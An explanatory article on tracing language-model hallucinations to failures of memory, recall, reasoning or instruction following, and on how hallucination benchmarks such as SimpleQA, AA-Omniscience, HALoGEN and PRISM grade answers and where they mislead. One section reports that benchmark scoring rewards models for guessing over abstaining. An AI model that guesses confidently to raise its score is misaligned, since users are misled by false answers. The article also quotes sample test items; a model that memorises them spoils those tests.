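# Finding where a language model's hallucination comes from: tests of memory, reasoning and instruction following

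## Where in producing an answer a factual error can arise

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer piece by piece, fitting each piece to everything before it. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by the model that is false or unsupported by the text the model was given. Engineers who want to prevent such errors need to know what caused them, because the repair depends on the cause. More training text may help a model that never learned a fact, but it is the wrong repair if a false sentence in the prompt caused the error.

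### From prompt to answer

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Because of the randomness, the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next, so a single answer is weak evidence about what a model can do.

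The computation passes through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components of a transformer, the usual design for these models. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process information within each position. Their behavior depends on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards. Training consists largely of predicting the next token in a vast amount of text and adjusting the weights to make the right token more probable.

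A model's facts are stored in its weights, though not as entries in a table. The model holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France in the sense that, after training, it gives "Paris" a high probability following the words "the capital of France is". According to earlier work summarized in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), attention carries information about the subject to the place where the model needs it, and MLPs in the middle layers do something like a lookup. The details vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the last token of the subject's name.

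Also unlike a database, a language model may give a fact correctly when asked in one way but not in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through the training of two open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and compared different ways of asking about the same fact, such as an open question and a statement to verify. A model that began to succeed in one format often did not begin to succeed in the other at the same time. A claim that a model knows a fact should therefore specify how the model was asked. A *stored fact* can be defined as one the model can reproduce when prompted with the kind of text it learned the fact from. *Recall*, which is harder, means producing that fact in answer to a question, without outside documents.

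Everything else enters as more tokens in the same sequence, including instructions ("answer in one word") and *supplied text*, meaning documents or statements that a user or search system places in the prompt. Many recent models also write *thinking*, intermediate text before the final answer, and each token of it becomes input for the next step. A false sentence in the thinking can therefore affect the answer much as a false sentence from the user can.

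### One wrong answer, and what to call it

A model asked "In one word, in which city was the director of the 2019 film *Parasite* born?" might answer "Seoul". The director, Bong Joon Ho, was born in Daegu. The mistake is natural because his family moved to Seoul while he was in elementary school and he went to university there.

One common way to label such errors is by whether the answer is false about the world or unfaithful to the supplied text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" back to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As models improved, the word came to cover factual errors with no document involved. An answer can be true about the world and still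 contradict the supplied text. In one example from the paper, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address.

The other label is *intrinsic* or *extrinsic*. In the older usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines the terms for models that answer from their weights, so that intrinsic means inconsistent with the input and extrinsic means inconsistent with the training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing hallucinations, counts both wrongly learned facts and broken instructions as hallucinations. Two papers can therefore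 report different hallucination rates for the same set of answers.

Liu and colleagues propose to handle this by making the standard explicit. An evaluator specifies a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world), what part of it the model can see, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim $c$ in the output $y$ to a prompt $x$ then comes out as true, false or unknown, and $y$ hallucinates if and only if

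$$T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}\quad\text{for at least one claim } c \text{ in } y.$$

If the prompt for the *Parasite* question includes no supporting text, the answer "Seoul" is factually false and, in the older sense, extrinsic. If the prompt includes a correct biography of Bong, the same answer is both false and intrinsic. If the prompt includes a mistaken biography that gives Seoul as his birthplace, the answer is faithful to the text, and whether it counts as a hallucination depends on $P$. These labels describe a mismatch between an answer and a standard, but they do not identify its cause, because very different processes inside the model can produce the same mismatch.

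### Six ways to arrive at "Seoul"

**The fact is not stored.** The training text may have said too little about Bong's birthplace for the model to learn it. The model still has to produce a next token, and "Seoul" is a good guess for a Korean filmmaker. It could also abstain (decline to answer), but training has to add this behavior, and it can fail. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that leads to "I don't know" by default, and that is switched off by internal features for familiar names. When the researchers artificially activated those features for an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model fairly consistently stated that he plays chess. The same error can happen without intervention if the model recognizes a name but has stored nothing else about the person. This could happen with Bong, whose name is much better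 known than his birthplace.

**The fact is stored wrongly.** Perhaps enough of the training text placed his birth in Seoul. The model then reproduces what it learned without further error. Wu and colleagues distinguish this case ("knowledge error") from the previous one ("knowledge missing"), although a single reply of "Seoul" looks the same in both.

**The fact is stored but not recalled.** The model would complete a biographical sentence about Bong with "Daegu" but does not give that answer when asked the question. Thinking often helps the model recall such facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare stored facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular ones by 11.3 points.

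A model can also choose a wrong answer because it is more strongly associated with the prompt than the right answer is. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of choosing between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. A model may pick Einstein because he is so strongly associated with the theory in the training text. When they tested models on pairs of similar scientists, many wrong choices persisted even though the model answered the relevant factual questions correctly in isolation. In their mathematical account, the odds of the wrong answer grow with how much more often the training text contained the misleading association. The account assumes that the prompt's wording does not shift those odds, which they accept will not always be true. Something similar could plausibly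 happen with "Korean director" and "Seoul".

**The two facts are not joined.** The question never names Bong, so the model has to get from *Parasite* to its director and from the director to his birthplace. It can fail at this even if it answers each half correctly when asked separately. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, with thinking switched off, on almost the same kind of question ("In what year was the director of Jaws born?"). Even when the models had answered each single fact correctly, they joined the two from memory only 37 to 64% of the time. When the facts were written in the prompt, under invented names, they succeeded every time. One possible reason, according to the review of research on models' internals in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), is that the linking item (here, Bong) often appears in the model's internal state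 but the later layers fail to use it.

The one-word limit means the model has to do both lookups before it writes anything, unless thinking is on and it can work through the steps first. Without the limit, it could write "The director is Bong Joon Ho, who was born in" and start the second lookup from the name it had already written.

The limit affects some models much more than others. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that, on questions that require chaining two facts and answering immediately, GPT-4 was correct 9.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. The last two scores were achieved with meaningless filler, the numbers 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro 46%. Gemini 3 Pro has no switch to turn thinking off, so its results rely on a workaround.

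Later models do better still. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports an informal comparison on 24 hand-written prompts, in which GPT-6 Astra never did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. One prompt required a model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra got it right in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30%, with no thinking tokens recorded for either. For a question as short as the *Parasite* one, then, the word limit is a much more plausible cause of error in an older model than in a recent one.

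An instruction that causes a factual error differs from an instruction that the model ignores. The answer "Seoul" follows the one-word limit but gets the birthplace wrong. The reply "He was born in Daegu" is factually correct but breaks the limit, a kind of failure that Wu and colleagues call an instruction-following error.

**The prompt contains a false statement.** A user might write "Bong, a native of Seoul, won the Palme d'Or for *Parasite*" before asking the question, or a search system might fetch a page containing the mistake. Wu and colleagues examined the model's attention in such cases. When the model lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it, attention concentrated on the misleading words and the answer followed them. They also found cases where the prompt gave correct evidence but the model still answered with a falsehood it had learned strongly. These cases are illustrative, and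 an attention map is weak evidence about causes. Still, they make it plausible that the same false sentence could mislead one model and not another, depending on how firmly each has learned that Bong was born in Daegu.

### Why the stages are only a scheme

Wu and colleagues organize their benchmark around three "stages of generation", which are memory, reasoning and instruction following. Their abstract lists memory, instruction and reasoning in that order, while their introduction puts instruction following first. The scheme is useful for sorting test questions because it encourages the designer to vary one demand at a time, but it is misleading as a description of what happens inside a model. A transformer has no memory module that runs first and passes its result to a reasoning module. Every token goes through the same stack of layers, with the question, the instructions and any supplied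 text all present in the input.

In a simple example, Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal features Claude 3.5 Haiku used to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One path went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step. A second path, running in parallel, skipped this step. Recalling that Dallas is in Texas was itself a step of the reasoning, so there was no point at which recall ended and reasoning began. The researchers caution that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes.

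Thinking makes errors of memory even harder to separate from errors of reasoning, because it can help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose thinking can be switched on and off, mostly on single-fact questions that need no reasoning, and found that thinking still improved accuracy. Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, up from 20.6% without thinking, and 55.4% on another, up from 45.7%. The rest of the gain seems to come mainly from related facts that the model writes down while thinking. For example, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but succeeded after listing the earlier kings.

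The same process can spread errors. On the first set of questions, thinking that contained only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, against 26.4% when it contained at least one false fact. Some of that gap probably arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. An error that looks like faulty reasoning may therefore come from a fact the model recalled incorrectly earlier in its thinking.

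Some parts of the model may still specialize in recall or reasoning. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) tests whether some layers matter more for recall and deeper layers more for reasoning, and treats how separate the two are as an open question. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) places tasks on a continuum between the two, arguing that most tasks need both.

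The six causes can act together in the *Parasite* question. Suppose the model stores Bong's birthplace so weakly that it produces "Daegu" only after a few sentences of thinking, and the user has switched thinking off and asked for one word. Letting the model think would fix the answer, and further training on Bong's biography might too. The error requires both the weak storage and the lack of room to think, so neither alone is the cause. A test can establish only that a particular change corrects the answer from "Seoul" to "Daegu" for this model under these settings.

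## What a score on the final answer does not show

Most hallucination benchmarks involve no such change. An evaluator asks a fixed set of questions, grades the answers and reports a total. A model that answers "Seoul" loses the same point whichever of the six causes produced the error.

### How the main benchmarks grade

Benchmarks from before 2025 now matter mainly for their grading rules, which later benchmarks inherited. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% on truthfulness by replying "No comment" every time. The researchers therefore also graded whether answers were informative. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions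 but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The human figures were 94% and 87%.

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to catch falsehoods that models had learned from human text. But a model could also answer wrongly because of a question's unusual wording, and the score would not distinguish the two causes. So they also tested models on questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception in them. Larger models did better on these and worse on the originals, which points to learned falsehoods.

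*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer (for example, who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010). A *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output, marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a successor still in use, cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked when Colombian municipalities were founded) and questions with disputed answers. It also corrected wrong reference answers.

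Both benchmarks combine two percentages into an F-score: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. With $c$ correct and $i$ incorrect answers to $N$ questions, the harmonic mean of the two is

$$F=\frac{2c}{N+c+i}.$$

Models that behave very differently can get nearly the same $F$. In the 2025 results from Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2. Opus 4 attempted about a third of the questions and got 54% of those right, while Flash attempted nearly all of them and got 29% right.

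Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, report the two kinds of behavior separately. Their 6,000 questions cover 42 academic and professional topics, and the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Counting $p$ partly correct answers and $a$ abstentions as well, they calculate

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

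The second formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. In April, the best accuracy Artificial Analysis had reported on the earlier question set was 57%, from GPT-5.5. Fable 5.2's two figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it fails to get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with 8%. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in an even smaller model,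 MiniCPM5-1B. A low rate is evidence that a model declines to answer when it would be wrong, but not that it knows much.

Longer answers need a different method, because a biography can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a chosen reference source supports. A model can raise this share by writing less or by declining the harder subjects. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: every fact has equal weight, nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and the source does not contradict itself. A biography of Bong Joon Ho with 19 true claims and one false claim, that he was born in Seoul, would score 95%. An evaluator would learn that the birthplace was wrong, but not why the model got it wrong.

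A good score on short questions does not guarantee accurate long answers, because a model can get a fact right when asked about it alone and wrong in a longer answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions alone and within a longer query, and found systematic differences between the answers. Within the longer answers, both correct claims and errors tended to occur in runs.

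Broader suites combine several tasks. In HaluEval, from 2023, a model mostly judges whether ready-made answers contain hallucinations, which tests its ability to recognize errors more than its tendency to make them. Bang and colleagues criticize HaluEval for not scoring refusals. Their own suite, HalluLens, generates 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation and measures how often a model refuses, how often it is wrong when it does answer, and how often it is correct. Of two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-405B refused 57% of these questions and got 27% of the rest wrong, while GPT-4o refused 4% and got 45% of the rest wrong. Another HalluLens task uses questions about invented animals and products, which the model should say are unknown. Mistral-7B failed to do so 86% of the time.

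HalluLens helps a little to separate causes because it draws on Wikipedia, which is very probably in every model's training text. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to mean that the fact was missing from the training text, though the model may still have failed to store it.

### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how much the total score leaves out. Models A and B each answer 100 factual questions with thinking switched off, and each gets 40 wrong. Suppose someone could look up the cause of every error.

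| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong, fact never stored | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong, fact stored but not recalled | 10 | 30 |
| Score if thinking recovers half of the recall failures | 65 | 75 |
| Score if new training text teaches half of the missing facts | 75 | 65 |

A developer who sees only "60%" cannot tell which repair would work better. The assumption that thinking recovers half of the recall failures is realistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tests storage and recall separately, found that thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. In the same study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 resembled Model B. They had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without thinking.

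If an application can always search, its developer may never need to know which model has which problem, because search can repair both. Haas and colleagues report that models with access to tools such as search get nearly everything on SimpleQA Verified right. The cause of the errors matters when search is slow, expensive or unavailable, or when the aim is to improve the model itself.

Output scores are also the right evidence for many decisions. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know how often each will give its staff a false answer, and an output score estimates this if the test questions resemble the staff's own. Scoring outputs requires no theory of what happens inside the model and no access to its weights, so it works for both closed and open models. It can also reveal that a repair aimed at the right cause has made the answers worse overall. An evaluator can learn a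 good deal more by counting abstentions separately, as the AA-Omniscience figures show.

The failure in the example has only two possible causes, but real test questions usually allow more. Wu and colleagues object to TruthfulQA and HaluEval because when a question requires several abilities, a failure could come from any of them. Even benchmarks of simple recall contain such questions. Haas and colleagues classify 7.3% of SimpleQA Verified as needing several steps and 3.7% as needing reasoning. One question is about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model that answers "28 years" instead of 30 may have the wrong birth year for either of them or have subtracted incorrectly.

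A question's instructions can add a further demand. In *HALoGEN*, a suite of 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) ask whether 7411 is a prime number and require the model to say yes or no before anything else. GPT-4 had a hallucination score of 86% on the group of tasks that includes this one. The score does not show whether the model is unable to test for primes at all or could do so if it were allowed to do the working first.

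### When guessing pays

A wrong answer also means that the model answered when it could have declined. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation of why this happens so often. The first part concerns training on text. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so if it has seen the birthday only once, it has little to go on. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

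The second part explains why later training does not remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $q$ of being right, guessing scores $q$ points on average and abstaining scores zero, so abstaining is never the better choice. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. A developer who tunes a model to do well on them is, in effect, training it to guess rather than abstain.

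Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q>t$. At $t=0.75$ a mistake costs three points, and at $t=0.9$ it costs nine.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that leaderboards have made models guess is less well established, because Kalai and colleagues argue for it from incentives rather than from a training experiment. There is some evidence that rewards can influence guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

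Scores that count abstentions can still favor guessing, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge about the F-score. In the formula above, one more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, with probability $q$, adds 2 to the numerator, so it raises the expected score whenever $q>F/2$. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains, on average, from any guess with more than a one-in-five chance of being right. The AA-Omniscience net score can instead favor abstaining. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36 models in the first results.

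The wording of the prompt can affect a score as much as the scoring formula. When the research group Epoch AI ran the *SimpleQA Verified* benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models that this was "a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carried no penalty. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch also retired its scores from runs without this instruction, because low accuracy in a model that declines most questions is weak evidence of what it could have recalled.

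Guessing makes both correct and wrong answers harder to diagnose. A model that answers "Seoul" whenever it is asked where a Korean director was born will sometimes be right, and those correct answers will look like stored facts. Its wrong answer about Bong Joon-ho has two causes, the missing fact and the failure to abstain, and a developer could repair either one.

### Errors that the model did not make

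Some recorded errors come from faults in the benchmark. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions. They used the disagreements to estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's items were faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, and for others reputable sources contradicted one another.

Judge models also make grading errors, though few when answers are short. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two. Answers are harder to grade when they hedge, approximate or say more than the question asked. Haas and colleagues found these cases by having the judge grade the same replies ten times and reading those that got inconsistent grades. One model answered 8,333 when asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer was 8,282, and the original judge marked the reply incorrect. Haas and colleagues now specify an acceptable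 range for such questions, and the revised judge accepts 8,333.

Judging longer text is less reliable. Ravichander and colleagues compared their judges with human annotators on 100 items per task. The two agreed on 92% of claims in simplified texts and 91% in summaries, but on only 83% of replies about meetings between historical figures who could never have met. In that task, the judge had to decide whether the model had accepted the false premise.

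One precaution is to use several judge models. *Thomson* (2026) describes FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that checks long answers against supplied text and combines the verdicts of three models from different companies. Another precaution is to avoid judge models. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) uses only the six HALoGEN domains that a program can check.

Small grading errors matter more for a diagnosis than for a ranking, because a diagnosis uses only the failures. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, but 5% of those answers are marked wrong because of mistakes by the judge or in the answer key. The evaluator will then record 14 or 15 errors, and nearly a third of them will be correct answers. This share grows as the model improves. Evaluators should therefore read the failed answers by hand before looking for causes.

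Leaked test questions cause the reverse problem, in which a correct answer overstates what the model knows. If a benchmark's questions and answers enter the training text, a model may reproduce an answer without being able to recall the fact in any other setting. Epoch suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. HalluLens guards against it by generating new questions for each evaluation. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average. Leaks therefore do not seem to be a general problem there, although the average could hide a leak that affected a single model.

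### Sorting errors by what the training text contained

HALoGEN goes further than the other output benchmarks because Ravichander and colleagues also tried to trace the errors to a source. They searched large collections of training text for the facts involved and sorted the errors into three types. In Type A, the correct fact was in the training text. In Type B, the text contained the incorrect fact, or something true that becomes false out of context. In Type C, the text contained none of these, and the model apparently made the answer up.

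The results differed by task, which is good evidence against any single explanation of hallucination. When models writing Python code imported packages that do not exist, the package names often appeared in the training text (Type B). The search found 21 of 29 such names for Llama-3-70B. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the text usually contained the right one (Type A). When they described impossible meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the text probably offered little basis for the story.

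The study by Ravichander and colleagues is weaker evidence about individual errors. Of the models they studied, only OLMo had publicly disclosed training data. For the others, they searched public web collections as stand-ins, using C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their search could also miss facts that a text implies without stating. And one error can belong to two types, since a large collection may contain both the truth and the falsehood.

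Finding a fact in the training text does not show that it influenced the answer, either. The invented package names include `my_class` and `your_module`, which are so generic that a model could produce them without copying them. In the senator task, a search would probably find the right college for most of the questions, including those the models answered correctly, because Wikipedia has an article on nearly every US senator. We would need to know how often the right college was also present for the correct answers before treating its presence as a clue to the errors.

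Type A also covers both causes that the invented example separates. The model may never have stored the correct fact from its training text, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. All 40 of Model A's errors and all 40 of Model B's could therefore be Type A.

An intervention would provide stronger evidence than a search of the training text, which would return the same documents whether or not they had anything to do with the error. A researcher could remove the suspect documents, train the model again and see whether the error disappeared. Ravichander and colleagues propose counterfactual studies of this kind as future work. Retraining a large model to explain one wrong answer is rarely practical, but changing the prompt is easy. An evaluator can ask the *Parasite* question again with thinking switched on, or without the one-word limit, and compare the answers over repeated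 tries. If "Daegu" appears only after the change, the change made the difference.

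## Building a test set that targets one kind of failure at a time

Asking one question in several versions is a good way to investigate a single error, but comparing models requires thousands of questions. An evaluator could try to write each one so that only one kind of failure is likely. For example, if a question supplies every fact it depends on, a wrong answer probably does not come from a missing fact. PRISM, which Wu and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, is the main attempt to do this for memory, reasoning and instruction following together. It has 9,448 questions in 65 subsets, and the researchers tested 24 models on it.

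### The four classes and some of their questions

PRISM's four classes are *knowledge error* (the model has stored a fact wrongly), *knowledge missing* (it has not stored the fact), *reasoning error* (it has the right facts but combines them badly) and *instruction-following error* (it breaks a constraint despite adequate knowledge and reasoning). Wu and colleagues divide these into 15 subtypes.

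| Class | Subtypes, with number of questions |
|---|---|
| Knowledge error (1,933) | Distorted facts (1,020), conflicting memories (178), confused identities (735) |
| Knowledge missing (2,078) | Specialist knowledge (857), fictional subjects (410), recent or changing facts (275), non-public information (536) |
| Reasoning error (2,995) | Logical fallacies (636), lost steps in a procedure (450), failure to integrate information (1,117), mathematics and code (792) |
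| Instruction-following error (2,442) | Format (408), length (616), language (614), complex instructions (804) |

A typical question about distorted facts asks for the real origin of the word "gringo", which a popular story traces to a song with the words "green grow". Some questions about confused identities concern word meanings, such as whether "thread" has the same sense in a sentence about a surgeon's needle and thread and in one about a woman who threaded her way through a crowd.

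One prompt in the knowledge-missing class is a request for the full transcript of the French representative's remarks at a closed meeting of the UN Security Council. Another is a question about the effects of Netflix's $82.7 billion purchase of Warner Bros. The correct reply to both is "No_Info", in the second case because the models' training data was supposed to end before news of the purchase. For specialist questions, such as whether aspirin can be used to prevent heart attacks, the model must choose between "true", "false" and "no info".

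Reasoning questions mostly contain the facts needed to answer them. In one, a news report describes shootings in Belfast during the night that killed two people and bombings in the afternoon that killed at least 11. The model has to say which attacks caused more casualties. Other questions ask the model to summarize or simplify a text, solve a math problem or write a computer program.

Instruction-following questions add a constraint to an ordinary task. A model may have to produce a legal prediction in a specified JSON structure (a data format that programs can read) or explain the calories in a serving of almonds without using a comma.

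### From 33,334 candidates to 9,448 questions

Wu and colleagues began with 33,334 candidates from existing benchmarks, human exams, encyclopedias, news reports and synthetic text. Cleaning reduced these to 28,042. Four "agents", which are language models with different prompts, then processed the rest:

- The first separated each candidate into a question, an answer and a source.
- The second looked for a passage in the source that supported the answer. The researchers discarded questions for which it found none.
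- The third assigned the question to one of the four classes.
- The fourth gave it scores from 1 to 10 for factuality, clarity and "discriminability", meaning how cleanly the question targets a single kind of failure. A question had to score above 7 on all three.

This left 14,582 questions for 80 expert reviewers. One panel of 40 checked that the knowledge questions depended on the model's memory. The other 40 checked that the reasoning and instruction questions could be answered from the information they contained. After several rounds of removing and revising questions, 9,448 remained.

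Discriminability matters most for diagnosis, but the standard for passing was not very high. In the scoring guide, a 7 or 8 means that an error would be "largely attributable" to one class, so a question could pass even if it might also cause other kinds of error. The *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that accompanies the paper describes the domain experts who reviewed the questions as research collaborators, so they were not outsiders.

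At least one bad question seems to have made it through this process. The paper's example for conflicting memories pairs a text about a Swiss motorway with a question about the "precise genre" of "A3 motorway". The expected answer is "Confoederatio Helvetica", the Latin name of Switzerland. The paper prints a shortened form of the question, but the missing words are very unlikely to make it a good test of memory.

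### Calculating a score

Where a question has a fixed answer, accuracy gives a score $S$ between 0 and 100. For open-ended tasks, a judge model awards $s$ points out of 5, and $S=100\cdot s/5$. Wu and colleagues define the hallucination rate as everything short of a perfect score:

$$\mathcal{H}=100-S.$$

The score for a class is the plain average of the rates for its subsets, and the overall score is the average of the four classes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score:

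$$\frac{13.80+6.35+19.68+15.77}{4}=13.90.$$

The averages give a question in a small subset much more influence than one in a large subset. The knowledge-error class includes eight small subsets on topics such as food, sports and religion. Together they contain 311 questions, or 16% of the class, but they determine more than half of its score. Opus 4.5 got nearly all of these questions right and did much worse on the large subsets. If every question counted equally, its knowledge-error rate would be about 24% instead of 13.80%.

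Neither figure estimates how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, on a benchmark of conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, the same model hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

### Results for 24 models

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced the best of them. Their hallucination rates varied most in reasoning:

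| Class | Lowest rate | Median | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | 13.80% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 18.9% | 26.20% (GLM-4) |
| Knowledge missing | 5.57% (GPT-5.2) | 8.8% | 18.42% (Llama-3-8B) |
| Reasoning error | 17.19% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 28.8% | 54.50% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Instruction-following error | 10.85% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 15.9% | 32.53% (Llama-3-8B) |

Gemini 3 Pro came second overall with 14.29%, and Gemini 3 Flash third with 15.55%.

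Wu and colleagues also compared how the models rank in each class. The ranking on knowledge error was most similar to the ranking on reasoning error and least similar to the ranking on instruction following. The rank correlations, calculated from the published class scores, are about 0.68 and 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The other four pairs of classes fall between these two values.

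The researchers conclude from their experiments that memory, reasoning and instruction following consistently trade off against each other. The rankings do not support this very well, because all six correlations are positive. If strength in one class generally came with weakness in another, some of them should be negative. A separate comparison of tuning methods on a small model provides better evidence for trade-offs.

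Another conclusion is that open models have nearly caught up with proprietary ones on missing knowledge but lag significantly in reasoning and instruction following. This looks right for reasoning, where the median rates are about 30% for open models and 25% for proprietary ones. It looks weaker for instruction following, where the medians are only a point apart and four of the six best models are open.

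### Labeling a question is not diagnosing an answer

The classifying agent is instructed to predict, from the question alone, what kind of mistake a language model is likely to make if it fails. A wrong answer to a question in the reasoning class therefore doesn't show that the model's reasoning failed. In the prompt's example, the question is why hurricanes rotate counterclockwise in the Northern Hemisphere, and the label is "knowledge error". A model that gets it wrong may have learned a false explanation, learned nothing about hurricanes, or failed to recall the right explanation.

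HALoGEN sorts errors after the model has made them, so it can at least give different labels to two models' errors on the same question. PRISM cannot, because it would give the *Parasite* question one label, and all six ways of arriving at "Seoul" would count toward the same class score.

Labeling in advance could still work if each question allowed only one kind of failure, but many of PRISM's questions probably allow more than one.

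The paper defines **knowledge error** in two ways. In the introduction, it means that the model has stored incorrect or outdated information. In the appendix, the largest subtype covers false answers that the model gives *despite* having the relevant knowledge, because of errors in representing, updating or retrieving it. Under the second definition, failing to recall a correctly stored fact is a knowledge error. Thinking might repair that failure, but would be less likely to help if the model had learned a falsehood. The description of the data says that the researchers looked for obscure entries that are *not* in the models' memory, which would make some of these questions tests of missing knowledge.

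The word-meaning questions are an even stranger fit, because PRISM counts their score as a measure of knowledge but its prompt for them tells the model not to rely on world knowledge. They come from *WiC* (2018), a dataset for testing whether a system can tell apart a word's meanings in context.

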